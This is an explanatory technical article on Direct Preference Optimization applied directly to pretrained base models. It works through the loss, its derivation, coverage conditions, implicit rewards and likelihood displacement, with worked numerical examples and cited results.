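# Direct Preference Optimization on base language models: what changes and why results differ

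## What are base models, supervised fine-tuning and DPO?

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, with one response in each pair labelled as better. Training raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues proposed the method in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique OpenAI had used to turn GPT-3 into a model that follows instructions. In *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (2026), Lambert dates DPO's dominance among open models to 2024.

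Developers normally apply DPO after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers. Some researchers have skipped that stage and applied DPO to a base model, which has only been pretrained, and their results conflict.

### What a base model does with a question

A language model processes text as tokens (words or fragments of words) and, at each position, assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To generate text, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it and repeats. A base model is a language model that has been trained only to predict the next token, typically on trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code. It has not yet been trained to treat its input as a request.

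In January 2022, OpenAI released InstructGPT, a tuned version of GPT-3. The Decoder's news article on the release, *OpenAI*, shows both models' outputs for a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. GPT-3 continued with four more requests, to explain gravity, relativity, the Big Bang and evolution to a six-year-old. InstructGPT wrote one sentence about people who went to the moon and took pictures, and stopped. Jan Leike, who then headed alignment research at OpenAI, told Axios in *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that GPT-3 was "trying to guess a pattern if this was text on a random webpage". Such a page could plausibly be a list of essay topics, a forum thread where people argue about the request, or a good explanation that continues into the next lesson.

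A base model assigns some probability to many continuations of the same prompt, including a plain answer. Calvin University's *Training Pipeline*, a set of course materials, shows this with a question about the capital of France. Its four sample completions are a set of quiz options, a list of questions about other capitals, a full sentence with the answer, and the single word "Paris". The useful response is already among them, but a user would complain about how rarely the model produces it and what text follows when it does.

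Following an instruction and stopping once it is done are separate skills. *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023) reports that phi-1.5, a small base model from Microsoft, "typically does not stop properly". When prompted for a polite complaint about a video game, it wrote one, then added a new exercise calling for a rude version and answered that too. It could still follow simple instructions and hold a basic chat, which the paper tentatively attributes to the exercises with answers in the synthetic textbooks in the model's training data. Lambert notes that base models are becoming more flexible through better data mixtures and midtraining, a late phase of pretraining on more carefully selected text. A finding about one base model may therefore not hold for another whose pretraining text contained far more questions with answers.

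### Supervised fine-tuning and the chat template

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the usual remedy. Developers collect prompts with responses worth copying, from human writers or from a stronger model, and continue training on those. For a prompt $x$ and an example response $y^*$, SFT minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x,\, y^*_{<t})$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model with its adjustable weights $\theta$, $y^*_t$ is the response's token at position $t$, and $y^*_{<t}$ is the part of the response before it. The loss falls when the model gives the example's next token a higher probability, so training directly pushes up the probability of every token in the response, including the last. Developers can also count the prompt's tokens in the loss. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025), a paper on a multilingual model, describes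 this option.

A model receives a conversation as a single string of tokens, so something in that string must mark who is speaking. Ordinary text labels are unreliable because the same text can appear inside a message and be mistaken for the start of a new turn. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) gives the example of a person who asks how developers use the label "User:" in model training. A chat template avoids this confusion by using reserved special tokens. One opens the system message (standing instructions to the assistant), others open the user's and the assistant's turns, and an end-of-turn token closes a turn.

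SFT examples normally use this format, and each example response ends with the end-of-turn token. The loss above therefore trains the model to predict that token when an answer is complete, and the program running the model stops generating when the token appears. The template's tokens may be rare or absent in a base model's training data, and ordinary web text doesn't train the model when to produce them. An instruction-tuned model is one that developers have trained to answer requests, using SFT and often preference methods afterward.

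It is unclear how much of this ability SFT creates and how much it merely brings out. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained models on responses alone, without the instructions, and the models still learned to follow instructions. Models trained on requests for poetry also followed requests for recipes. The researchers interpret the responses-only result as a sign that pretraining already teaches a mapping from instructions to responses, which the later training reveals. These findings give only limited support for skipping SFT, because both experiments changed the training data but still used SFT's method of raising the probability of good responses token by token.

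### Preference pairs and the usual order of training

SFT gives a model responses to copy, but it can't mark one response as worse than another. A preference pair does this by combining a prompt with two responses, one chosen (the better) and one rejected (the worse). Lambert's slides again use the moon landing as an example. One response describes how the Apollo program led to a successful landing in 1969 and how astronauts collected samples. The other describes people who built a special rocket, walked around on the moon and came home safely. Both are fluent and end where they should. The second is better for a six-year-old, so a human judge, or a model standing in for one, would mark it as chosen.

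Even the rejected response in that pair is a competent answer, and the same is often true in public datasets. UltraFeedback, a commonly used one, has 64,000 prompts, each with responses from four language models, and GPT-4 scored every response. *ZEPHYR* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023) used it to train a chat model of the same name, taking the highest-scoring response to each prompt as chosen and one of the other three at random as rejected. Pairs built this way mostly compare two models' attempts at an answer, so they seldom include the mistake a base model is prone to, which is responding with a list of further questions.

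The usual order is pretraining, then SFT, then preference training. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes the method that established this order. Labelers wrote demonstrations for SFT and compared the model's outputs. OpenAI trained a separate reward model to predict the labelers' choices, then used reinforcement learning to raise the reward. Labelers preferred the outputs of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. DPO replaces the reward model and the reinforcement learning with a single loss on pairs of compared outputs. It keeps the SFT stage, and Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) give the usual reason in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, which is that SFT teaches the model to follow instructions and preference learning builds on that ability.

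Recent work mostly follows this order. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) trained its models with SFT on about four billion tokens, then with DPO using settings taken largely from OLMo 3, an open model family. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) trained all its base models with SFT on 200,000 dialogues before any DPO. A paper can therefore mention both base models and DPO even if every run in it includes SFT.

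### The DPO loss

Rafailov and colleagues derive the DPO loss from the objective that RLHF maximises. Its building block is a fraction that compares two models' probabilities for the same response $y$:

$$\rho(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

With $\rho$ as shorthand for that fraction, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\rho(y_w)-\beta\log\rho(y_l)\big)\big]$$

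The symbols mean the following:

- $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one (the letters stand for "winning" and "losing").
- $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of preference pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it.
- $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training. $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability it gives to the whole response $y$, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.
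- $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen model against which DPO measures every change in probability. It is usually a copy of the starting model.
- $\beta$ (beta) is a positive number that controls how strongly the loss holds the trained model to the reference.
- $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The logarithms are natural.

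Each fraction, $\rho(y_w)$ or $\rho(y_l)$, measures how far training has raised or lowered the probability of a response relative to the reference. Beta times the logarithm of this fraction is the response's implicit reward, called implicit because no separate reward model produces it. The margin is the chosen response's implicit reward minus the rejected one's. The logistic function converts the margin into an estimated probability that the chosen response wins the comparison, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that estimate.

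In an invented example, the reference gives the chosen response a log probability of −120 and the rejected one −110, which are plausible values for responses of about a hundred tokens. Training starts from an exact copy of the reference, so both fractions equal 1, and both implicit rewards and the margin are 0. Since $\sigma(0) = 0.5$, the loss is $-\log 0.5 = 0.693$. The rejected response is about 22,000 times ($e^{10}$) as likely as the chosen one under the reference, but this doesn't affect the initial loss. Any DPO run that starts from its own reference begins with a loss of 0.693, whatever the model or data.

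Suppose that after some training the log probabilities are −115 for the chosen response and −125 for the rejected one. With beta at 0.1, the value Tunstall and colleagues used, the implicit rewards are 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 and 0.1 × (−15) = −1.5. The margin is 2, $\sigma(2)$ is 0.881, and the loss has dropped to 0.127.

Log probabilities of −130 and −140 would have given implicit rewards of −1 and −3, and therefore the same margin and loss. But the chosen response would then be far less probable than at the start of training. Both responses would have lost probability to other text, and the loss does not depend on what that text is.

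Beta determines how far the model must move from the reference to reach a given margin. A margin of 2 requires a difference of 20 between the two log ratios when beta is 0.1, but only 4 when beta is 0.5. A lower beta therefore allows larger departures from the reference. Rafailov and colleagues show that each update raises the log probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight proportional to $\sigma(-\text{margin})$. This factor is 0.5 at the start of training and 0.12 at a margin of 2, so pairs the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin have little further influence.

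### DPO without the supervised stage

DPO-only training means running DPO on a base model without an SFT stage first. The base model is both the starting point and the reference. Training starts from its weights, and therefore from its behaviour, such as writing lists of questions or answers that run on. A frozen copy serves as the reference and supplies the denominators in the loss throughout training, however much the trained model changes.

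The starting model and the reference model in DPO can be different. A developer could start from the base model and measure changes against an SFT model, or the other way round, though the margin would then no longer begin at 0. If DPO-only training turns out badly, the cause may be a starting point that rarely produces an answer, or a reference that ties the model to the statistics of web text. An experiment that only removes the SFT stage changes both at once, so it can't show which one is responsible.

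Rafailov and colleagues used a fine-tuned model as both the starting point and the reference. No SFT model was available for their dialogue experiment, so they fine-tuned a base model, Pythia-2.8B, on the chosen responses before running DPO. They recommend this step whenever the SFT model behind a dataset is unavailable, to narrow the gap between the reference and the unknown model that generated the pairs. DPO can also be applied directly to a base model, because the loss needs only probabilities that any language model can provide.

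Studies disagree about how well DPO works on a base model that has had no supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Tunstall and colleagues titled an appendix to the Zephyr paper "SFT is a required step before DPO" after a model trained with DPO alone scored far below its SFT-trained counterparts on chat benchmarks. Other studies report gains from DPO on base models without SFT. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because they often rest on different comparisons. Tunstall and colleagues compared their DPO-only model with models that had been through SFT, and their ablation gives no score for the untouched base model. A study that reports a gain may have measured it from that lower starting point.

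## Does the derivation of DPO require a fine-tuned reference model?

The derivation of DPO does not require a fine-tuned reference model. It works with any reference model that gives every possible response a probability above zero, and a base model does. The original DPO paper brings in SFT separately, by assuming that an SFT model generated the preference pairs. Those pairs also determine whether training comes close to the model that the derivation describes.

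### From a reward to a loss

The derivation starts from the objective that RLHF maximises for each prompt $x$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The reward $r(x,y)$ measures how good response $y$ is. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses drawn from $\pi$. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as $\pi$ moves probability to responses that are rare under the reference.

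Rafailov and colleagues combine the two terms into one average and divide by $-\beta$, which turns the maximisation into a minimisation of

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\frac{1}{\beta}r(x,y)\right]$$

They then define a new distribution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

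Dividing by the partition function $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. In terms of $\pi^*$, the quantity to minimise becomes $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)-\log Z(x)$. Only the KL term depends on $\pi$, and it reaches its minimum of zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum. It is the reference model's distribution with each response's probability multiplied by the exponential of its reward divided by $\beta$, then rescaled.

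Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible response, which is out of the question for a language model. DPO gets around this by solving the formula for the reward instead:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Preference data enters through the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of comparisons, under which the probability that $y_w$ beats $y_l$ is $\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$. Both responses belong to the same prompt, so the subtraction removes $\beta\log Z(x)$:

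$$p(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

Putting the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of the unknown $\pi^*$ and taking the negative logarithm of this probability gives the DPO loss.

None of these steps depends on how developers trained $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Rafailov and colleagues prove that beta times a log ratio can express any reward function, up to a term that depends only on the prompt and affects neither the preferences nor the optimum. Their proof assumes a positive beta and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)>0$ for every prompt and response. The second condition matters because the optimum multiplies the reference's probabilities, so a response with zero probability under the reference would keep it whatever its reward. A language model gives every token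 a positive probability at every position, so every finite response also has a positive probability. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, accordingly describe the reference as "a pretrained or finetuned language model".

### Where supervised fine-tuning enters

In the DPO procedure that Rafailov and colleagues outline, developers sample two responses per prompt from the reference model, have people label them, and then minimise the loss with that same reference. In practice, most developers reuse a public dataset of responses that another model generated. Rafailov and colleagues use that other model as the reference if it is available. It is usually an SFT model, which is why the reference is usually one too. If it isn't available, they fine-tune a model on the chosen responses and use that instead, as in their dialogue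 experiment. This reduces distribution shift, the difference between the responses in the data and those the reference would produce.

The paper's three experiments each stand in a different relation to this rule:

| Task | Reference model | Source of the pairs | Beta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing film reviews positively | GPT-2-large after SFT on IMDb reviews | The reference model | 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5 |
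| Summarising Reddit posts | GPT-J after SFT on human-written summaries | A different SFT model with similar training | 0.5 |
| Single-turn dialogue | Pythia-2.8B after SFT on the chosen responses | An unknown large language model | 0.1 |

The film-review experiment was the only one in which the pairs came from the reference model itself. The researchers sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 review openings and formed six pairs per opening, using a sentiment classifier instead of human labellers. The summarisation experiment suggests that a close match can be enough. Its pairs came from a different model, though both that model and the reference model had already learned to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4 judged DPO's summaries better than the human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the reinforcement-learning algorithm that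 RLHF commonly uses. None of the three experiments used an untouched base model as the reference, so they don't measure how much the substitute SFT step contributes.

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, tested the effect of distribution shift more directly. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, then ran DPO on SafeRLHF, a dataset of preferences about safety and helpfulness. The share of safe responses rose from 41.6% to 55.4%. When they fine-tuned the Alpaca model on SafeRLHF's safe responses before running DPO, and used the result as the reference model, the share reached 71.8% and the helpfulness score improved from −4.19 to −1.62.

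This result supports the original paper's rule, with two reservations. Both reference models had been through SFT, so the experiment shows the value of a reference that resembles the data but provides little evidence about base models. The results also don't include a score for the second reference before DPO. Further training on safe responses would probably make a model safer by itself, so some of the gain may come from that training.

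A base reference also weakens the original reason for the KL penalty. In RLHF, the penalty keeps the model near text for which the reward estimates are accurate. If the reference is a base model and the preference pairs come from chat models, the penalty instead keeps the model near web-like continuations, and the pairs contain no information about the reward of such text.

### How far the optimum moves from a base reference

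The formula for $\pi^*$ shows how much a base reference would matter if training did reach the optimum. Suppose a base model gives well-formed answers a total probability of 0.1%, and every such answer has a reward 1 higher than every other continuation. The odds of a well-formed answer are 1 to 999 under the reference and $e^{1/\beta}$ times that at the optimum.

At a beta of 0.1, the multiplier is $e^{10}$, about 22,000, and the odds become 22 to 1 in favour of an answer. At a beta of 0.5, it is $e^{2}$, about 7.4, and the odds are still 135 to 1 against. The table also includes a reference model that already answers 90% of the time, as an SFT model might.

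| Answers under the reference | Answers under the optimum, beta 0.1 | Answers under the optimum, beta 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 96% | 0.7% |
| 90% | over 99.99% | 98.5% |

In this example, beta hardly matters if the reference model already answers most of the time. If the reference is the base model, beta determines the outcome, with answers and other text equally likely at a beta of about 0.145. Raising the share of answers from 0.1% to 96% increases the reward by 0.96 and produces a KL divergence of about 6.4. The penalty is beta times that divergence, so it is smaller than the reward gain at a beta of 0.1 (0.64) but larger at 0.5 (3.2). Both values of beta appear in the original paper, so a setting that suited an SFT reference could leave a base model almost unchanged, even with perfect optimisation.

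The reward advantage matters as much as beta, because they appear in the formula only as a ratio. An advantage of 1 means that a judge prefers an answer to another continuation 73% of the time. That is low if the other continuation is, for example, a list of further questions. A 99% preference for the answer would imply an advantage of 4.6, and the optimum at a beta of 0.5 would then assign answers a probability of 91%. But preference data can only show this advantage if some of the pairs compare an answer with that kind of continuation.

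### Why training need not reach the optimum

The derivation of DPO assumes a reward for every response, but the loss depends only on the probabilities of the responses in the preference data. These responses usually come in pairs of well-formed answers.

The answers in the example could be split into two equally likely kinds, A and B, at 0.05% each. If all pairs compare A with B, A wins 73% of the time, and beta is 0.1, the loss is lowest when A is about 22,000 times as likely as B. A model can meet this condition by producing A 96% of the time, by producing A 0.1% of the time and other continuations 99.9% of the time, or by almost never producing either kind. All three models have the same loss, but only the first is useful as an assistant.

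Fisch and colleagues prove a general version of this. They assume that no response appears in more than one pair and that the model can set each response's probability independently. The lowest possible loss then requires only that the probability of each rejected response fall to zero and that of each chosen response stay above zero. Nearly all the probability can move to responses that never appear in the training data. Changing beta can slow the approach to such a solution, but it doesn't change the set of solutions. One result is likelihood displacement, in which the probability of the chosen responses falls while the margin grows.

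Xu and colleagues give a smaller counterexample with three responses and preference data containing a single comparison, between the first two. A model that gives the chosen response 10%, the rejected one 0% and the unseen third one 90% minimises the DPO loss. PPO can't produce this model because the reference in the example gives the third response a probability of zero. This limits how well the example applies to language models, whose references never assign exactly zero. PPO is safer more generally because it samples responses from the model during training and applies the reward and the KL penalty to them, whether or not the preference data contains anything similar.

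Assuming independent probabilities is also pessimistic, because a real model uses the same weights for all responses, so training on two answers changes the probability of text that appears in neither. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, tested how much this helps in a small simulation. They gave 100 artificial responses 16 numerical features each and made the reward a weighted sum of those features. They trained on 10,000 comparisons among the first 50 responses. DPO raised the probability of the best response, which was not in the data, even as the probability of the preferred responses in the data fell. In a second simulation, with 500 responses and no shared features, DPO raised the average probability of the unseen half regardless of quality.

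Whether the first simulation is a good guide to base models depends on which features differ within the pairs. In a linear model like the simulated one, each DPO update is proportional to the chosen response's features minus the rejected one's. Suppose one feature records whether the text is a well-formed answer. If both responses in every pair have that feature, the difference is zero and its weight never changes, so DPO would learn which answers are better without learning to answer. A real network is not linear in this way, and training on pairs of good answers may well make answers in general more or less likely. The mathematics doesn't determine which, so this has to be tested experimentally.

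The derivation also allows $\pi$ to be any distribution, but a network with a fixed number of weights can't represent every one. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) shows that DPO then finds the closest reward function the model can express, where "closest" depends on how often each pair appears in the data. Even with unlimited, noise-free preferences, the trained model can end up worse than the one it started from, so a developer can't count on a larger dataset of the same pairs to fix a poor result. This applies to SFT references as well.

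### Coverage conditions for offline DPO

DPO is an offline method, which means it learns from a fixed set of pairs and never sees a judgement of anything it generates during training. Theorists describe what such data must contain in terms of coverage. Song and colleagues study the case where the reference generated the pairs. Their strongest condition, global coverage, is that for every model $\pi$ that training could produce,

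$$\max_{x,y}\;\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\le C$$

for some constant $C$. No response that a trained model might favour can be too rare in the distribution behind the data.

They prove that this condition is necessary and sufficient for a guarantee. If it holds, and the implicit reward has an average squared error of at most $\varepsilon$ on the reference's own responses, DPO falls short of the optimum by at most an amount proportional to $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. Without the condition, a model can have an accurate implicit reward on those responses and still be infinitely bad under the RLHF objective, because it gives some probability to a response that the reference never produces. A weaker condition is enough for online reinforcement learning, which penalises divergence on the model's own samples, so the reference only has to cover models within a limited KL divergence of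 itself.

The failure case can't strictly occur when the reference is a language model, because no probability is exactly zero. But the guarantee is still of little use because $C$ is enormous. A single response with a log probability of −120 makes $C$ at least $e^{120}$, or about $10^{52}$. This applies to both base models and SFT models, so global coverage does not distinguish them.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, use a weaker condition that measures coverage by the average of $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ over responses from $\pi$. For existing methods such as DPO, the number of pairs needed grows with the largest average among all the models that training could produce. For their own method, χPO, it grows only with the average for the one model it is meant to match. In the example above, suppose that model always answers and keeps the reference's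 relative probabilities among answers. The average is 1,000 if the reference answers 0.1% of the time and 1.1 if it answers 90% of the time, so even χPO's guarantee requires roughly 900 times as many pairs from the base reference.

χPO changes one line of DPO. It replaces $\log\rho$ with $\rho+\log\rho$, where $\rho$ is the ratio of the trained model's probability to the reference's, and this penalises large increases much more heavily. The change guards against raising responses that the data says little about. It also works against what a base model needs, which is a very large increase in the probability of rare answers. With a reference at 0.1% and a beta of 0.1, the optimum under χPO gives answers about 0.9%, compared with 96% under the DPO objective. A much smaller beta would allow more movement, at the price of weaker protection. Huang and colleagues also guarantee that their method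 never does much worse than the reference, but this is small comfort when the reference almost never answers.

Later theory has mostly confirmed that covering the target model is the right condition. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for $f$-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (2025) proves that this coverage is necessary and sufficient for near-optimal learning under a KL penalty, in a simplified setting where a learner picks one action per prompt. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) builds on the same condition. The sufficiency result relies on pessimism, which means lowering the estimated reward of responses that are scarce in the data, and plain DPO doesn't do this. According to *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026), comparable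 methods without pessimism need either data that covers every candidate model or an amount of data that can grow exponentially as the KL penalty weakens. The guarantees are therefore weakest at a low beta, which the worked example seemed to recommend for a base reference.

All of this applies to pairs that the reference model generated. DPO-only training on a public chat dataset instead uses pairs from other models, which contain many good answers but almost none of the continuations that the base model produces. Pairs sampled from the base model would rarely contain answers. If 0.1% of its samples were answers, only about one pair in 500 would include one, or roughly 128 pairs from 64,000 prompts, the number in UltraFeedback.

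A base model that answers more often would do much better. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) defines coverage as the probability that a pretrained model gives to high-quality responses, and argues that it determines whether later training can succeed. It finds that next-token prediction tends to improve coverage, but that pretraining loss can be a poor guide to it. Two base models with similar losses could therefore respond quite differently to DPO.

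Collecting new data during training can also improve coverage. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) analyses training in rounds, where each round uses new pairs drawn from the latest model. It shows that an early round can produce a model whose samples cover the target better than the original samples. It also shows that a well-designed sampling distribution, computed before training starts, can provide nearly optimal coverage for all rounds.

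## How does the implicit reward behave when the reference is a base model?

At the first step of DPO-only training, the implicit reward is zero for every response because the trained model and the reference are still identical. The same is true when an SFT model serves as its own reference, but that model already answers questions. Anything a base model learns about answering has to come from the DPO updates.

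### What cancels in the gradient

For a single pair with margin $m$, the gradient that Rafailov and colleagues derive is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

Training moves the parameters against this gradient. The bracket sets the direction of the step, and the factor in front sets its size. The factor is largest for pairs that the implicit reward ranks wrongly. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model's text could degenerate.

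The reference model affects only the weight, through the margin. Every margin starts at 0, so every pair starts with the same weight, $\beta/2$. The base model therefore matters at first as the starting point, because the bracket contains its gradients. It matters as the reference once the margins differ.

The log probability of a response is a sum over its tokens:

$$\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\sum_t\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

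If both responses open with "The moon landing was", the terms for those words are the same in both sums because each word follows the same text, so they cancel from the margin and the gradient. DPO therefore doesn't directly make a base model more likely to open an answer this way, even if the model rarely does so. It also doesn't directly make the template tokens that open the assistant's turn more likely, because developers normally treat them as part of the prompt.

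Once the responses diverge, the same token follows different text in each, and the cancellation is no longer exact. If both responses finish with the end-of-turn token, for example, the bracket contains that token's gradient after the chosen text minus its gradient after the rejected text. If the network represents the two contexts similarly and makes similar predictions, the two gradients mostly cancel. The same applies to an assistant's tone or habit of answering directly when both responses share it.

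If the chosen and rejected responses share a prefix, the prefix's terms cancel exactly in the difference between their implicit rewards. Other features the responses share should nearly cancel too, but this is an inference about how networks represent text, and it fails for some pairs. For example, if the rejected response runs on until the length limit, only the chosen one contains the end-of-turn token, so DPO trains the model to stop. SFT can teach these features without such a contrast because its gradient has no term for a rejected response.

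The gradient also explains how the chosen response can lose probability. Write $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the two gradients in the bracket. A small step of plain gradient descent on one pair changes the chosen response's log probability and the margin as follows:

$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\;\propto\;\|g_w\|^2-g_w\cdot g_l,\qquad \Delta m\;\propto\;\|g_w-g_l\|^2$$

The margin can't decrease, but the chosen response's probability falls whenever $g_w\cdot g_l$ is larger than $\|g_w\|^2$, which happens when the two gradients point in similar directions and the rejected response's gradient is larger. The two terms of the DPO gradient separately raise the chosen response's probability and lower the rejected one's, as DPO is usually described, but their combined effect doesn't always do both.

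### The same changes from two references

In an invented example, both responses are 100 tokens long and beta is 0.1. The base reference gives the chosen response a log probability of −300 and the rejected one −250. Training lowers these to −310 and −280, so the implicit rewards are −1 and −3 and the margin is 2. The loss drops from 0.693 to 0.127, even though the chosen response is now about 22,000 times less likely than before training.

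The table applies the same changes to an SFT reference that starts at −120 and −110.

| | Base reference | SFT reference |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen response | −300 → −310 | −120 → −130 |
| Rejected response | −250 → −280 | −110 → −140 |
| Margin | 0 → 2 | 0 → 2 |
| Loss | 0.693 → 0.127 | 0.693 → 0.127 |
| More likely response after training | Rejected, by a factor of $e^{30}$ | Chosen, by a factor of $e^{10}$ |
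| Typical probability per token of the chosen response after training | 4.5% | 27% |

The two runs would produce identical training curves, and the chosen response became less likely in both. But the SFT model still gives the response's tokens an average probability (geometric mean) of 27%, so its samples will often resemble that response in style and content. The base model gives them an average of 4.5%, so it will usually write something else.

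Even if DPO had produced the whole margin by raising the chosen response's log-probability, it would have raised it only from −300 to −280, still far short of −120. Reaching −120 with the rejected response unchanged would require a margin of 18, at which the weight $\sigma(-m)$ is about 0.000000015. Training a real network may raise both responses together, which could close the gap without affecting the margin, but no term in the loss favours this.

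The example also assumes that SFT narrows the gap between the two responses from 50 to 10. This is less certain than the general rise in their probabilities. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned several pretrained models on chosen responses and found no significant improvement in how often the models gave the chosen response the higher probability. They did not find this surprising, since SFT never marks a response as worse.

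### Pair accuracy and ranking accuracy

Researchers often track the share of pairs with a positive margin. Chen and colleagues call this reward accuracy and contrast it with ranking accuracy, the share of pairs for which the trained model gives the chosen response at least as high a probability as the rejected one. The two measures can give opposite results. In the example above, both models are right by reward accuracy, but only the SFT model is right by ranking accuracy. Chen and colleagues consider ranking accuracy more important in practice because a model generates text from its own probabilities, without dividing them by the reference's.

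They also show how low the loss must go to correct a ranking. Let $c$ be the rejected response's log probability minus the chosen one's under the reference. The trained model ranks the pair correctly if and only if

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}\le-\log\sigma(\beta c)$$

With beta at 0.1, the SFT reference in the example ($c=10$) requires a loss of 0.313 or less, so a loss of 0.127 is low enough. The base reference ($c=50$) requires a loss of 0.0067 or less, and by the time the loss gets that low, the weight on the pair is close to zero.

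Chen and colleagues found that both pretrained models, such as Mistral 7B and OLMo 7B, and fine-tuned models had low ranking accuracy on most preference datasets. They also used DPO to train GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B and Llama-2-7B on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. In the Pythia run that they present in detail, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the initially wrong rankings when validation loss was lowest. Most of the growth in the margin came from pairs that were already ranked correctly. The paper says the reference model typically comes from SFT, so this figure is weak evidence about DPO-only training, but the threshold on the loss holds for any reference model.

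Released models show the same shortfall. Without length normalisation, the DPO-trained Zephyr had a ranking accuracy of 42% on the AlpacaFarm validation set. The researchers calculated that perfect optimisation would have given between 90% and 100% on the same measure, depending on beta. Normalising for response length raised Zephyr's accuracy to 54%.

High ranking accuracy doesn't guarantee good text either, because a model can rank two given responses correctly while rarely producing anything like them. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4 judge 500 of Pythia-2.8B's responses at successive checkpoints during DPO training. Early on, the model's win rate rose along with its ranking accuracy. Later, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell, even though the test loss was still improving. The researchers suspect that pushing the margin too far damages the text-generation ability the model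 acquired in pretraining. A base model relies almost entirely on that ability, so the risk may be greater without SFT, though the experiment didn't test this.

In the limiting case, Xu and colleagues' three-response example, the loss can reach its minimum no matter how unlikely the chosen response is. A developer monitoring a DPO-only run therefore needs the chosen responses' log probabilities and some samples from the model, as well as the margin.

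### Likelihood displacement on base models

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, tested likelihood displacement in nearly the simplest possible setting. Each prompt asked whether the model would say a particular statement, and each response was a single token, such as Yes, No or Never. They ran DPO on one prompt at a time for 100 steps with beta at 0.1, using ten different prompts per setting, and excluded runs in which the loss rose at any step. One set of runs started from base models, and another started after one epoch of SFT on the chosen tokens.

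The table gives the largest fall in the chosen token's probability between any two steps, averaged over runs.

| Model | Chosen over rejected | Base model | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.89 → 0.74 | 0.96 → 0.27 |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.98 → 0.85 | 0.85 → 0.01 |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.86 → 0.28 | 0.99 → 0.77 |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.46 → 0.36 | 0.65 → 0.44 |
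| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.94 → 0.10 | 0.99 → 0.03 |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.99 → 0.00 | 0.98 → 0.39 |

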